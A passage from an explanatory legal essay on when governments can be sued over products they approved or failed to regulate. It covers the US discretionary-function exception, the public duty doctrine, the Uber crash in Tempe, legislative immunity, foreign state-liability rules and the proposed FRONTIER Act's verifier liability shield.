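The appeals court let Gaubert pursue the complaints about day-to-day management because it held that the exception protects planning and not operations. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). It explained that a discretionary act is one that involves choice or judgment, and that officials make such choices in operations as well as in planning. As a result, much of the "planning" language in *Dalehite* lost its force.

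The Court also held that when a statute, regulation or agency guideline allows an official to exercise discretion, courts must presume that the official's acts in exercising it are grounded in policy. The claimant then has to allege facts that show otherwise. The official's actual state of mind is irrelevant, because the question is whether the actions are by their nature "susceptible to policy analysis". Gaubert could not succeed by showing that nobody had considered policy before advising on a bankruptcy, because such advice could serve the policies behind bank supervision, such as protecting the federal insurance fund.

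The Court gave the example of a bank regulator who negligently hits another car while driving to a meeting. Driving involves discretion, but the exception does not cover these choices because they are not grounded in regulatory policy.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but also wanted to ask whether the official's job included weighing policy. In his example, drawn from the fertiliser in Texas City, a dock foreman decides to stack the bags too tightly. The exception should not protect him, even if he carefully balances cost against safety, because that trade-off is not his responsibility. The other justices did not adopt this additional requirement.

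### Vaccine and fallout

The polio cases that followed *Berkovitz* show how a definite rule can help a claimant. A single federal judge in Maryland, J. Frederick Motz, heard a group of them as *In re Sabin Oral Polio Vaccine Products Liability Litigation*. After examining how officials had applied the monkey test, he held the government liable in 1991 because they had approved vaccine that did not satisfy the regulation, which gave them no policy choice. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1993. Although this was after *Gaubert*, the presumption in the government's favour did not protect it, because courts do not reach that presumption when a rule leaves officials no choice.

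*Allen v. United States* had the opposite outcome. Between 1951 and 1962 the government tested nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada, and fallout drifted over towns in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers that they blamed on the fallout. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 representative claims and in 1984 found the government liable in ten. He faulted officials for failing to measure people's exposure properly, to warn them, or to teach them simple precautions to reduce it, but he did not object to the decision to test the weapons.

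An appeals court reversed in 1987. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, had a general statutory duty to protect health, but no statute or regulation specified how it should monitor fallout or what it should tell the public. The judges therefore treated the safety programme as part of the government's policy choices about testing. Judge Monroe McKay joined them reluctantly, remarking that the rule that the king can do no wrong still prevailed "in all but the most trivial of matters". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the victims got nothing from the courts, although Congress later set up payments for some of them.

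The appeals court decided *Allen* a year before *Berkovitz*, but the two-step test would probably have led to the same result. A general duty to protect health does not prescribe a course of action, and a decision about how much to tell the public during a weapons programme is easy to describe as policy. The polio claimants won because a written rule prescribed what officials had to do. The people living downwind of the tests suffered harm on a larger scale, and a trial judge had found serious negligence, but neither fact affects whether the exception applies.

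### The raid on the wrong house

A 2025 Supreme Court decision has reopened the argument about how far the discretionary-function exception should reach, although the case did not involve regulation. Before dawn on 18 October 2017, an FBI team broke down the door of Trina Martin's home in Atlanta, set off a flashbang grenade, handcuffed her partner and pointed guns at them. Her seven-year-old son was in another room. The agents had a warrant for a house on a different street. The agent in charge said his personal GPS device had misdirected him, and later threw the device away.

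Martin's family sued the United States for negligence and for intentional torts such as assault and false arrest. The Act has a separate exception for intentional torts, but Congress narrowed it in the 1970s after federal narcotics agents raided the homes of two innocent families in Collinsville, Illinois. The amendment, which courts call the law enforcement proviso, lets people sue the United States for six intentional torts, including assault and false arrest, when federal law enforcement officers commit them.

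The Eleventh Circuit appeals court had rejected the negligence claims because the agent had discretion over how to prepare for the raid. It held that the proviso exempted the intentional-tort claims from the discretionary-function exception, but it rejected those claims too, reasoning that federal law overrode the state tort law on which they depended.

In *Martin v. United States* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected both of the Eleventh Circuit's special rules. It held that the law-enforcement proviso qualifies only the intentional-tort exception, so the discretionary-function exception can still bar claims of assault or false arrest. It also held that the government cannot use the supremacy of federal law as a defence, because the Federal Tort Claims Act makes the United States liable under state law on the same terms as a private person. The Court sent the case back without deciding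 whether the discretionary-function exception covers a raid on the wrong house.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have gone further. She accepted that executing a warrant always takes some discretion, but in a passage that SCOTUSblog quotes, she found it hard to see what policy judgment was involved in using a personal GPS or failing to check the street sign or mailbox number. She also thought that courts should remember the Collinsville raids when they interpret the exception, because Congress had amended the Act to help victims of such raids.

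On 7 October 2026 three judges of the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the exception barred all of the family's claims against the government. According to *Atlanta family's landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges* (Manins, 2026), the judges called the precedent that bound them "a mess" and urged the full court to reconsider it. Judge Adalberto Jordan wrote that other appeals courts were stuck in the same "doctrinal bog". As of 25 November the Eleventh Circuit was still considering whether to rehear the case, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Martin v. United States*.

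The same three judges revived the family's separate claim that the agent had violated their constitutional rights. They thought a jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake. The law that protects federal employees from ordinary tort suits does not cover constitutional claims. A year earlier, the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2025), had instead predicted that the family's only real hope was to sue the government. Suing an individual official will rarely help someone harmed by a licensed product, though, because a careless approval seldom violates the Constitution.

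### Whether courts read the exception too widely

The statute protects conduct "based upon" the exercise of discretion. Sisk (2025), a law professor's article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that an act cannot be based on a judgment that nobody made. On this view, courts have stretched the exception to cover policies that government lawyers think up afterward, leaving victims of plain carelessness without compensation. In Martin's case, the government did not try to show that the agent had weighed any policy. It argued only that no law prescribed how he should find the house and that locating a suspect is open to policy analysis.

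Most federal appeals courts accept this kind of argument. According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, eight agree with the Eleventh Circuit that officials need not have actually exercised discretion. Only the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, requires the act to be grounded in the policy of the regulatory regime.

Courts also disagree about whether the exception can protect unconstitutional conduct. The Eleventh and Seventh Circuits have held that it can, while other circuits treat it as obvious that no official has discretion to violate the Constitution. The First Circuit takes the latter view, and in 2009 it upheld an award of more than $100 million to men who had gone to prison after FBI misconduct in a murder case.

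Courts have also read an implied discretionary-function exception into the Suits in Admiralty Act, which lets people sue the United States over accidents at sea but does not contain the exception. One did so in 1984, and in July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) followed that precedent, saying it had to even if the claimants were right that the earlier court had erred.

The exception's success rate is harder to establish than the criticism suggests. Sisk reports empirical evidence that the government "almost invariably prevails" under the modern approach. This is strong evidence about the cases that judges decide, but weaker evidence about grievances in general, because the government can settle claims it expects to lose and lawyers turn away clients whose cases look hopeless. Contino and Kuersten cite a Justice Department count of 3,030 new tort suits against the United States in the 2022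 fiscal year, but that total doesn't help much because it covers all kinds of tort, including minor accidents on federal property, where the exception may never come up.

The defence of the exception rests on the separation of powers. Congress and the executive decide how much public money to spend on safety, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. A judge in a tort case sees one crash and one family's loss, but not what the FAA would have had to give up to inspect every lavatory bin. A large award of damages would still put pressure on the agency to inspect them. The defence also draws on Congress's worry in 1946 that officials would make choices just to avoid lawsuits.

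Defenders can also justify the presumption in *Gaubert*. If immunity depended on an official's actual reasons, claimants would question officials under oath, and the government would have to go through much of a trial before a court decided whether it was immune. Agencies would learn to add policy justifications to their files to secure immunity. Officials also make many sensible trade-offs without writing them down, and it would be odd to protect only the documented ones.

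These are good reasons to protect decisions like the one in *Varig*, but they apply much less to the agent who raided the wrong house. Voters don't debate whether FBI agents should read street signs, and a court that awarded damages for failing to read one would not be setting policy. Asking whether an act is "susceptible to policy analysis" can protect too much, because a lawyer can find a policy reason for nearly anything. For example, a lawyer could argue that skipping a check saves time and so conserves resources. The same argument would have protected the Coast Guard in the lighthouse case, but the Coast Guard lost that case.

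The Act's other limits also reduce the danger to policymaking. A judge hears these claims without a jury, the government does not pay punitive damages, and payments usually come from the central fund rather than the agency's budget.

A court could require the government to show, from manuals or established practice, that its officials make the type of decision at issue on policy grounds. This would demand more than a hypothetical policy without raising questions about any official's state of mind. The FAA could easily have shown this for spot checks, but it is hard to see how the FBI could have done so in Martin's case.

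Harvey (2026), in *Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception*, suggests two reforms for claims against federal law enforcement. One is to make the government prove that the exception applies, since claimants must now overcome a presumption that most police conduct is protected. The other is to remove protection from operational staff who have no authority to make policy, which is close to what Scalia proposed in 1991.

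The Supreme Court may not side with critics of the discretionary-function exception soon. The *Harvard Law Review* comment was somewhat hopeful because *Martin* paid close attention to the statutory text, which favours the critics. But in 2026 the Court ruled 5–4 for the government in *Postal Service v. Konan*, which concerned the Act's exception for lost and undelivered mail. As Vladeck explains in *213. The Federal Tort Claims Act*, people cannot get damages under the Act even when they have good evidence that a postal worker deliberately withheld their mail because of their race.

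Even if the critics win, people harmed by products that the government approved may gain little. Approving a vaccine or an aircraft usually involves weighing risks against benefits, or deciding how far to trust a manufacturer, and the officials who do it often have authority to make policy, so a court that demanded a real policy judgment would often find one. The question of whether officials had a choice is a bigger obstacle for these claimants, because their cases depend on whether Congress or the agency wrote a rule definite enough for an official to break. Anyone suing over an AI model that officials had reviewed under voluntary guidance would face the same difficulty.

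## Whether a licensing body owes a duty to the people harmed

A claimant who gets past the discretionary-function exception must still prove that the officials owed them a duty of care. Many courts conclude that because a licensing body serves the general public, it owes no duty to the particular person who was hurt. Some states also have statutes that protect permit decisions from liability. And because a company usually causes the harm more directly, the claimant must show that the official's mistake also counts as a cause.

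### A duty to everyone

Under the public duty doctrine, an official who owes a duty to the public at large does not owe it to any individual member. *The Public Duty Doctrine & State Governmental Tort Liability* (Harrison, 2025) traces the rule to *South v. Maryland*, an 1856 Supreme Court case about a sheriff who had failed to protect a man from a mob. The Court held that the state could prosecute an officer who breached a public duty, but that the victim could not sue. Most states still apply the doctrine in some form.

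Building inspection is a typical example, according to MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington State. A city that had to compensate every owner of a defective house would in effect be insuring the builders. The Tennessee Supreme Court said in 1995 that courts and juries are poorly equipped to judge how a community should have used its resources to protect people.

Critics reply that legislatures already weighed these worries when they waived immunity and listed the exceptions, so a court that applies the doctrine restores part of the immunity the legislature removed. Alaska's Supreme Court made a similar objection in 1976, in a case about a hotel that burned down after state inspectors had found fire hazards there, calling the doctrine "in reality a form of sovereign immunity". Oregon's Supreme Court agreed in 1979, in a case against a city that had licensed a taxi company without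 the insurance the city's ordinance required.

Illinois dropped the public duty rule in *Coleman v. E. Joliet Fire Prot. Dist.* (2016), a suit over the death of Coretta Coleman, who called 911 in 2008 because she could not breathe. The operator transferred her call without explaining it. The first ambulance crew left when nobody answered the door, and the dispatcher sent a second to the wrong street. It reached her house 41 minutes after her call. The Illinois Supreme Court's decision allowed her family to continue their suit. Appellate Strategist described the court as sharply divided, and the four justices who voted to abolish the rule did not agree on why.

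The Washington Supreme Court narrowed the public duty doctrine in *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), where an emergency crew stationed three blocks from a couple's home took more than 15 minutes to arrive because it had gone to a nursing home by mistake. As Fire Law Blog explains, the court confined the doctrine to duties that come from statutes, so it does not apply to ordinary common-law duties. The ruling helps a patient whose ambulance is late but not someone harmed by a licensed product, because a licensing duty nearly always comes from a statute.

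Other states still apply the doctrine in full. The Utah Department of Commerce's *New Case Summary* (2025) describes a ruling that the doctrine barred residents from suing Salt Lake City over homeless encampments on city land. In Iowa, city officials responsible for safety inspections invoked the doctrine against claims by victims of an apartment building collapse in Davenport. The trial judge refused to dismiss the claims, and the state's Supreme Court dismissed the officials' appeal, according to Iowa Appeals.

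The doctrine has exceptions. New York's version, which its Court of Appeals confirmed in *Ferreira v City of Binghamton* (2022), requires the claimant to prove a "special duty". The same court's *Maldovan v County of Erie* recognises three ways to do so. The claimant may belong to a class that a statute was meant to benefit, the municipality may have voluntarily taken on a duty to the claimant, or it may have taken control of a known danger. Someone harmed by an approved product would probably have the best chance with the first. A rule about testing a vaccine is plausibly meant to benefit the people who will take it, and the judges in Mary Jane Griffin's case reasoned in much the same way.

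### What a private person would owe

In a federal claim, whether a licensing body owes a duty depends on the Federal Tort Claims Act's comparison with "a private individual under like circumstances", a phrase Contino and Kuersten quote from the statute.

In *United States v. Olson* (2005), the Supreme Court took literally the Federal Tort Claims Act's comparison of the government with a private person. Two injured Arizona miners had blamed federal mine inspectors for failing to prevent an accident. The appeals court let them sue because Arizona would have held a public body liable in that position. The Supreme Court reversed and told the lower court to look for the nearest private equivalent, such as a private safety inspector. By the same logic, the public duty doctrine should not apply in federal cases, because it protects only public bodies. Courts have been inconsistent, and Harrison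 cites a federal judge in Florida who relied on the doctrine in 2020 to dismiss a claim against the United States.

The nearest private equivalent of a licensing agency is probably an organisation that certifies products, and such organisations can be liable. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. But her claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which the Federal Tort Claims Act separately excludes. In 1961 the Supreme Court used that exception to bar a claim by a family who had overpaid for a house after a careless federal appraisal. In 1983 it let a different homeowner sue because federal officials had undertaken to supervise the building work.

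The Act applies state law, so a claimant who shows that officials broke a federal testing rule must also identify a state tort rule that would make a private tester liable for the same mistake.

### Taking on a safety task

State law often supplies that rule through the idea of an undertaking, which means that someone who starts to help without being obliged to must do it carefully. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Indian Towing*. Once ships had come to depend on a lighthouse, the Coast Guard had to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

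Many courts follow the version in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. It applies to anyone who provides a service to one person that they should recognise as necessary to protect another. If they do it carelessly, they are liable for physical harm to that other person when one of these is true:

- their carelessness increased the risk of harm
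- they had taken over a duty that the person they were serving owed to the victim
- the harm happened because somebody relied on the service.

A licensing body can contest all three conditions. Whether a careless check increased the risk depends on what would have happened without it. A spot check that misses a defect leaves passengers no worse off than if nobody had checked. But if the law kept a product off the market until an official approved it, a careless approval exposed people to it. I think this is the claimant's best argument. The second condition seldom helps, because the manufacturer usually still has its own duty to make a safe product. Reliance is hard to show unless someone behaved differently because of the check, for instance a company that dropped its own tests.

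Courts more readily allow claims against a government when its officials take part in the dangerous activity. LSU Law Center's *Ministerial Tasks* describes a rabies experiment that a federal doctor helped supervise in a state-run laboratory. A worker exposed to the virus suffered severe, permanent brain damage, and an appeals court held that the discretionary-function exception did not bar a claim that the federal government had failed to warn him.

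Section 324A covers free services as well as paid ones, so a review can fall under it even if it is called voluntary. This could matter for the federal review of frontier AI models, although few people can rely on a test whose results officials keep secret.

### No constitutional duty to protect

The Constitution offers little more protection. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, Joshua, and had recorded suspicious injuries, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Due Process Clause restrains the state's own conduct and does not oblige it to protect people from private violence. The state does owe that duty to people in its custody.

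The majority remarked that the county had not created the danger Joshua faced. Many lower courts have since allowed claims where officials did create or worsen a danger, but they usually require conduct that shocks the conscience, and many also require a threat to a particular person or small group. A pedestrian hit by a car that officials recklessly approved will rarely be able to show either.

### Statutes that protect permits

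Section 818.4 of California's Government Code protects a public entity from liability for issuing, refusing or revoking a permit, or for failing to do so, where the law authorises it to decide (Public.law, *CA Gov't Code Section 818.4*). Section 818.6 also protects public entities from liability for failing to inspect property they do not own, or for inspecting it negligently (Public.law, *CA Gov't Code Section 818.6*).

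The two sections differ in how much they protect public bodies. In *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977), the county had issued a building permit without checking, as state law required, that the builder carried insurance for his workers. About a month later, one of the workers, Richard Morris, fell from a platform and became paraplegic. He would have been entitled to more than $200,000 if the builder had been insured. The Supreme Court of California held that section 818.4 protects only discretionary decisions and that the county had no discretion to skip the check, so Morris could sue the county.

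The court drew on an earlier case in which an uninsured bus company injured someone and then became insolvent. Section 818.4 did not protect the state's Public Utilities Commission, because the commission had been obliged to revoke the company's licence and had not done so. The same commission approved Cruise's round-the-clock robotaxis in 2023, but section 818.4 would very likely protect that approval because it required judgment.

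California gives public bodies stronger protection for inspections than for permit decisions. Los Angeles failed to record a notice that a property was substandard, although its own ordinance required one, and a landslide later destroyed the house. CP&DR's *Municipal Liability* reports that the state's Supreme Court ruled for the city by six votes to one. *The Broad Immunity for Negligent or Omitted Inspections Trumps Public Entities' Liability*, an article by the law firm Rutan & Tucker, concludes that the inspection immunity prevails even when officials break a mandatory rule. A claimant in California therefore has a better chance of success by showing that an official broke a rule about granting the permit, since a complaint about a bad inspection will probably fail.

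Arizona's courts abolished sovereign immunity in 1963 and the public duty doctrine in 1982, and the legislature responded in 1984 with a statute that restored some of the protection. Under the Arizona State Legislature's *12-820.02. Qualified immunity*, a public body is not liable for issuing a permit, failing to revoke one or missing violations during an inspection of someone else's property, unless an employee intended to cause injury or was grossly negligent. The legislature's *12-820.01. Absolute immunity* has neither exception and covers decisions about "fundamental governmental policy", including how to spend existing resources. Tennessee's statute, which Harrison quotes, grants immunity for permits and inspections without an exception for gross negligence.

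### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 was in Arizona at the governor's invitation. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that supported the testing of self-driving vehicles and created an oversight committee of eight state employees, which had met twice by the time of the crash. In December 2016 Ducey welcomed Uber's cars "with open arms and wide open roads", contrasting Arizona with the bureaucracy in California.

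In September 2018 Herzberg's husband and daughter each demanded $5 million from the state. In their notice of claim, described in Phoenix New Times' *$10M Claim Blames Ducey, State for Uber Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*, they alleged that Ducey had issued the order without properly investigating the safety of Uber's cars, and that the state's oversight was wholly insufficient. They blamed a "rush to be first" in the technology boom. A separate $10 million claim against the city concerned a brick path across the road's central reservation that looked like a crossing, despite signs against crossing there.

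The claim against the state would have had to overcome the Arizona statute. The executive order was a policy decision by the governor, which is close to the center of what absolute immunity protects. If a court had instead treated the order as permission for Uber, the family would have needed to prove gross negligence. Arizona courts read the word "approval" broadly. Osborn Maledon's *Watson v. Apache County* (2008) describes immunity covering county staff who had only told a couple they could build a fence. The family's best evidence was perhaps that the oversight committee hardly ever met, although the state could have called that a decision about resources.

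Tempe could have made a similar argument about the path. An Arizona appeals court held Phoenix immune for not improving an outdated bus stop where a car struck a waiting girl, according to KGUN 9's *Ruling upholds dismissal of suit over Phoenix bus stop crash*. But Tempe's position was weaker because it had built the path itself. The city did not respond to the claim, though it dug up the bricks and planted trees there.

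Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. The family's lawyer said only that the matter "has been resolved", Courthouse News reported. The claims against the state and the city do not appear to have produced a published ruling, so it remains unclear whether Arizona owed Herzberg a duty because it had invited the tests.

### When the company's act breaks the chain

Even if the family had established a duty and overcome the immunity, they would still have had to prove that better oversight would have prevented the death. The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled its emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the system did not alert the safety driver, who was looking down. A regulator might have discovered this by asking how the car would stop in an emergency, but probably not by asking Uber only for a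 general assurance of safety.

A permit can be a necessary condition of an injury without being a legal cause of it. Courts ask whether a later event was a superseding cause, one that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under section 449 of the *Restatement*, a third party's act is not a superseding cause if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Supervising test cars is meant to catch unsafe cars and careless operators, so it would be odd if Uber's carelessness excused the state for not supervising it. Pfizer's sale of the vaccine didn't excuse the government in Griffin's case either, because officials had released the lot so that Pfizer could sell it.

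The chain of causation is more likely to break if the company deceives the regulator, because a careful official might have approved the product on the same false evidence. It may also break if the company uses the product in a way the permit forbids. In either case, the claimant can argue that the official should have checked for that deception or misuse.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department contributed to Herzberg's death. That finding would not have helped her family much in court, because federal law bars the use of the Board's reports in damages suits. Arizona also divides fault among everyone responsible, including companies that have already settled, and each defendant normally pays only its own share. If a jury had put most of the blame on Uber and its driver, the state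 would have owed little.

Changes after approval also make claims harder to prove. A vaccine lot stays the same after release, but a developer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after officials have reviewed it. If the model then injures someone, the claimant has to show that the danger was already detectable during the review.

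## The immunity of legislatures and the laws that shield developers

Someone hurt by an approved product may blame lawmakers most, either for never regulating it or for passing a statute that stops victims from suing its maker. American law protects lawmakers even more firmly than regulators. A regulator who breaks a definite rule can lose the protection of the discretionary-function exception, but no such rule governs how a legislator votes.

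### Why a vote cannot lead to damages

The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution bars anyone from questioning members of Congress "in any other Place" about their speeches and debates in either house. The Supreme Court reads the clause to cover votes, reports and committee work, and in 1972 it extended the protection to aides who help with them. That year it also let prosecutors charge a former senator with taking a bribe, provided they could prove the crime without inquiring into his legislative acts. If a company bought a member's vote for a liability shield, prosecutors might therefore be able to charge the member, but nobody could win damages from the member over the vote.

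The clause protects only Congress, but the Court has given similar immunity to other legislators. In *Tenney v. Brandhove* (1951), William Brandhove had urged California legislators not to fund a state senate committee, and he alleged that the committee then summoned him to a hearing to intimidate him. The Court held that legislators are immune from civil rights suits when they act within "the sphere of legitimate legislative activity", even if their purpose is unworthy.

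*Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998) applied the rule to local government. Janet Scott-Harris was the only employee of a city department in Fall River, Massachusetts. After she tried to dismiss a politically connected temporary worker accused of racist remarks, the city abolished the department. A jury found that Scott-Harris's complaint had been a motive. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the mayor and a council member were immune, because whether an act is legislative depends on its nature, not on the motive behind it. The mayor's acts of proposing the budget and signing the ordinance also counted as legislative. By that reasoning, a governor who signs or vetoes a bill on AI is also immune.

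Suing the government instead of the politician rarely helps. A city can be liable if its ordinance violates the Constitution, but the Federal Tort Claims Act lets the United States rely on any legislative immunity its legislators or employees would have had. Section 818.2 of California's Government Code protects public bodies from claims that they harmed someone by passing an "enactment" or by not passing one. The code's definition of "enactment" includes regulations, so the section also protects an agency that had the power to write a safety rule but didn't.

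Courts can still strike down an unconstitutional statute. If the statute shielded developers from liability, striking it down could revive the claims it had blocked. But a court has nothing to strike down when a legislature has passed no law.

The government sometimes has to pay when Congress changes the law. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract after Congress withdrew favourable accounting treatment that regulators had promised to savings banks that took over failing ones. A developer with a contractual promise from the government might use the same argument, but a bystander injured by the developer's model has no contract to enforce.

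### Systems in which a state can owe money for a law

European Union law makes a country liable for damage that its parliament causes by breaking EU law. The rule began with a case against Italy, which had failed to carry out a directive (an EU law that each country must turn into national law) protecting the unpaid wages of employees whose employers became insolvent. In *Francovich* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that workers could claim damages from the state on three conditions. The directive had to be meant to give rights to individuals, it had to be possible to tell from its provisions what those rights were, and the state's breach had to have caused the loss. Andrea Francovich himself won no damages because the directive turned out not to cover employers like his.

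*Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996) dealt with laws that a parliament had passed, in areas where it had wide discretion. A French brewery had stopped exporting to Germany because its beer did not meet German purity rules. In the same judgment the Court considered a British statute that had excluded Spanish-owned fishing boats. A claimant in such a case must show that:

- the rule of EU law that the state broke was intended to confer rights on individuals
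- the breach was sufficiently serious
- there was a direct causal link between the breach and the damage.

A breach is sufficiently serious if the state "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits on its discretion. Courts look at how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left, whether the breach was deliberate, whether any legal mistake was excusable, and whether an EU institution contributed to the breach. A breach that continues after a court has established it is always sufficiently serious. The claimant does not have to prove negligence as well. The brewery lost when its case returned to the German courts, but the fishing companies won in the House of Lords in 1999.

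Claims over AI safety would often fail the condition that the breached law must be intended to give rights to individuals. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that EU limits on air pollution did not entitle a Paris resident to damages for ill health, because the limits protected the environment and human health in general. This resembles the American public duty doctrine.

An injured person would have a better claim under the EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which makes producers liable for defective software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. In another 1996 case, *Dillenkofer*, the Court held that taking no steps to implement a directive by its deadline is in itself a sufficiently serious breach. If a country missed this deadline and its courts rejected a claim that the directive would have allowed, the victim could try to recover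 the loss from the state.

The United Kingdom abolished the right to *Francovich* damages when it left the EU. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, the right ceased at the end of 2020, but claimants had two more years to start claims over earlier breaches.

French courts can award compensation for losses caused by a valid law. In 1934 parliament banned the sale of cream substitutes not made entirely from milk, to protect dairy farmers. A company called La Fleurette had to stop making a product that contained peanut oil and egg yolk, although nobody had found it dangerous. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in 1938 that the public should bear the cost of a measure taken in the general interest. A claimant must show that the law caused an unusually severe loss, that only a small number of people suffered it, and that parliament had not ruled out compensation.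 The court clarified in 2003 that parliament's silence does not rule it out.

In *Gardedieu* (2007) the Conseil d'État extended the state's liability to laws that breach France's international commitments. While a dentist was challenging his pension contributions in court, parliament passed a law that retrospectively validated the decree behind them. The court found that this violated his right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights and awarded him about €2,800. Claimants must prove the breach, the loss and the causal link between them, but not that the loss was severe or special, and the state must compensate the whole loss. In 2019 the court extended liability again, to laws that the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews statutes, has declared unconstitutional.

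The La Fleurette rule could help victims of a liability shield. If France protected AI developers to build a national industry, a few badly injured people could argue that they were bearing a loss for everyone's benefit. The argument would weaken as the number of victims grew, because the loss would no longer be special, and parliament could defeat it by expressly excluding compensation.

Canada allows damages only for laws that violate the constitution, and only in extreme cases. Joseph Power lost his job as a medical radiation technologist because of an old criminal conviction. He could not get his record suspended because parliament had retrospectively made people with his kind of conviction permanently ineligible. Courts later held the retrospective provisions unconstitutional. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Power* (2024), the government asked for absolute immunity from damages, and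 a majority of the Supreme Court refused. A claimant must show that the law violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that it was either clearly unconstitutional or passed in bad faith or as an abuse of power. The court must also consider damages an appropriate remedy. The dissenting judges who favoured absolute immunity thought the threat of damages would intrude on parliament's work.

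In all these systems except France under La Fleurette, the claimant must show that the legislature broke a higher law. A country that merely passed a poor AI law, or none, would usually owe no compensation.

### What Congress has been asked to do

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for AI. It asked Congress to pre-empt, or override with federal law, state AI laws it considered too burdensome. It also asked Congress to stop states penalising developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models. Congress would have to specify in any such statute whether it blocked only state enforcement or private lawsuits as well.

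Congress has already barred most private suits against gun makers for crimes that other people commit with their products, through the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005). The victim can still sue the criminal, who often has no money. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack might not even be able to identify the attacker.

The framework only makes recommendations and has no legal force. Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026, and its prospects are mixed. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that many members of the incoming Congress want stricter regulation, but their bills would need to survive a presidential veto. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed each federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, argues that no president or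 agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a more detailed proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026), the draft would have combined federal rules on frontier AI with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary negligence law, would have remained in force.

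In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption made it harmful overall. He expected courts to judge a state law by its effect instead of its wording. The Supreme Court had done this when it treated California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs as an attempt to regulate slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow the state to do. Under that approach, the draft would have overridden parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly chatbot laws that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model. Bullock worried most about laws that states had not yet written.

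After seven weeks of comments, the two sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into a narrower bill, which they introduced on 23 July. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

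The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The ban has no expiry date and would take effect immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks under federal law. During that time, a state could not enforce its own version of this requirement.

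The bill does not shield developers from damages. It expressly preserves generally applicable state laws, which should protect negligence claims. But the ban also covers any "other requirement" a state imposes, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a similar word in the law on medical devices included duties under tort law. A patient whose heart catheter had burst could not sue its maker for negligence because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device. Claims that a maker broke the federal rules can still go ahead. The patient would have had great difficulty suing the agency for approving the device, so federal law can leave an injured person without a claim against either the maker or the agency.

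### The shield for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would protect the private inspectors it relies on. It would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess how well the developer controlled catastrophic risks. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that the June draft had also offered verifiers a liability shield.

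Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. Catastrophes are defined as specified events, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence, so someone who lost only property would have no claim against the verifier. A verifier that followed the department's rules and guidelines could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, and a victim could not demand its internal documents until a judge had considered whether to dismiss the case.

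The case for this shield is that few organisations would agree to inspect frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. Victims could still sue the developer, which would be a very large company. But the developer pays the verifier, and Bullock argues that auditors who compete for such clients will be tempted to demand less of them. He writes that under Illinois's audit law, only the uncertain threat of tort suits discourages companies from hiring lenient auditors. The federal bill would leave developers open to such suits but protect verifiers from nearly all claims over a catastrophe. To keep verifiers strict, it would rely mainly on officials who can refuse or revoke their licences.

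Those officials would be hard to hold liable. The bill lists findings that require them to revoke a licence, and an official who made such a finding but left the licence in place would have broken a mandatory directive. But officials would rarely have to make such a finding, because it would depend on judgments such as whether a model's benefits outweighed its risks. The discretionary-function exception protects that kind of choice.

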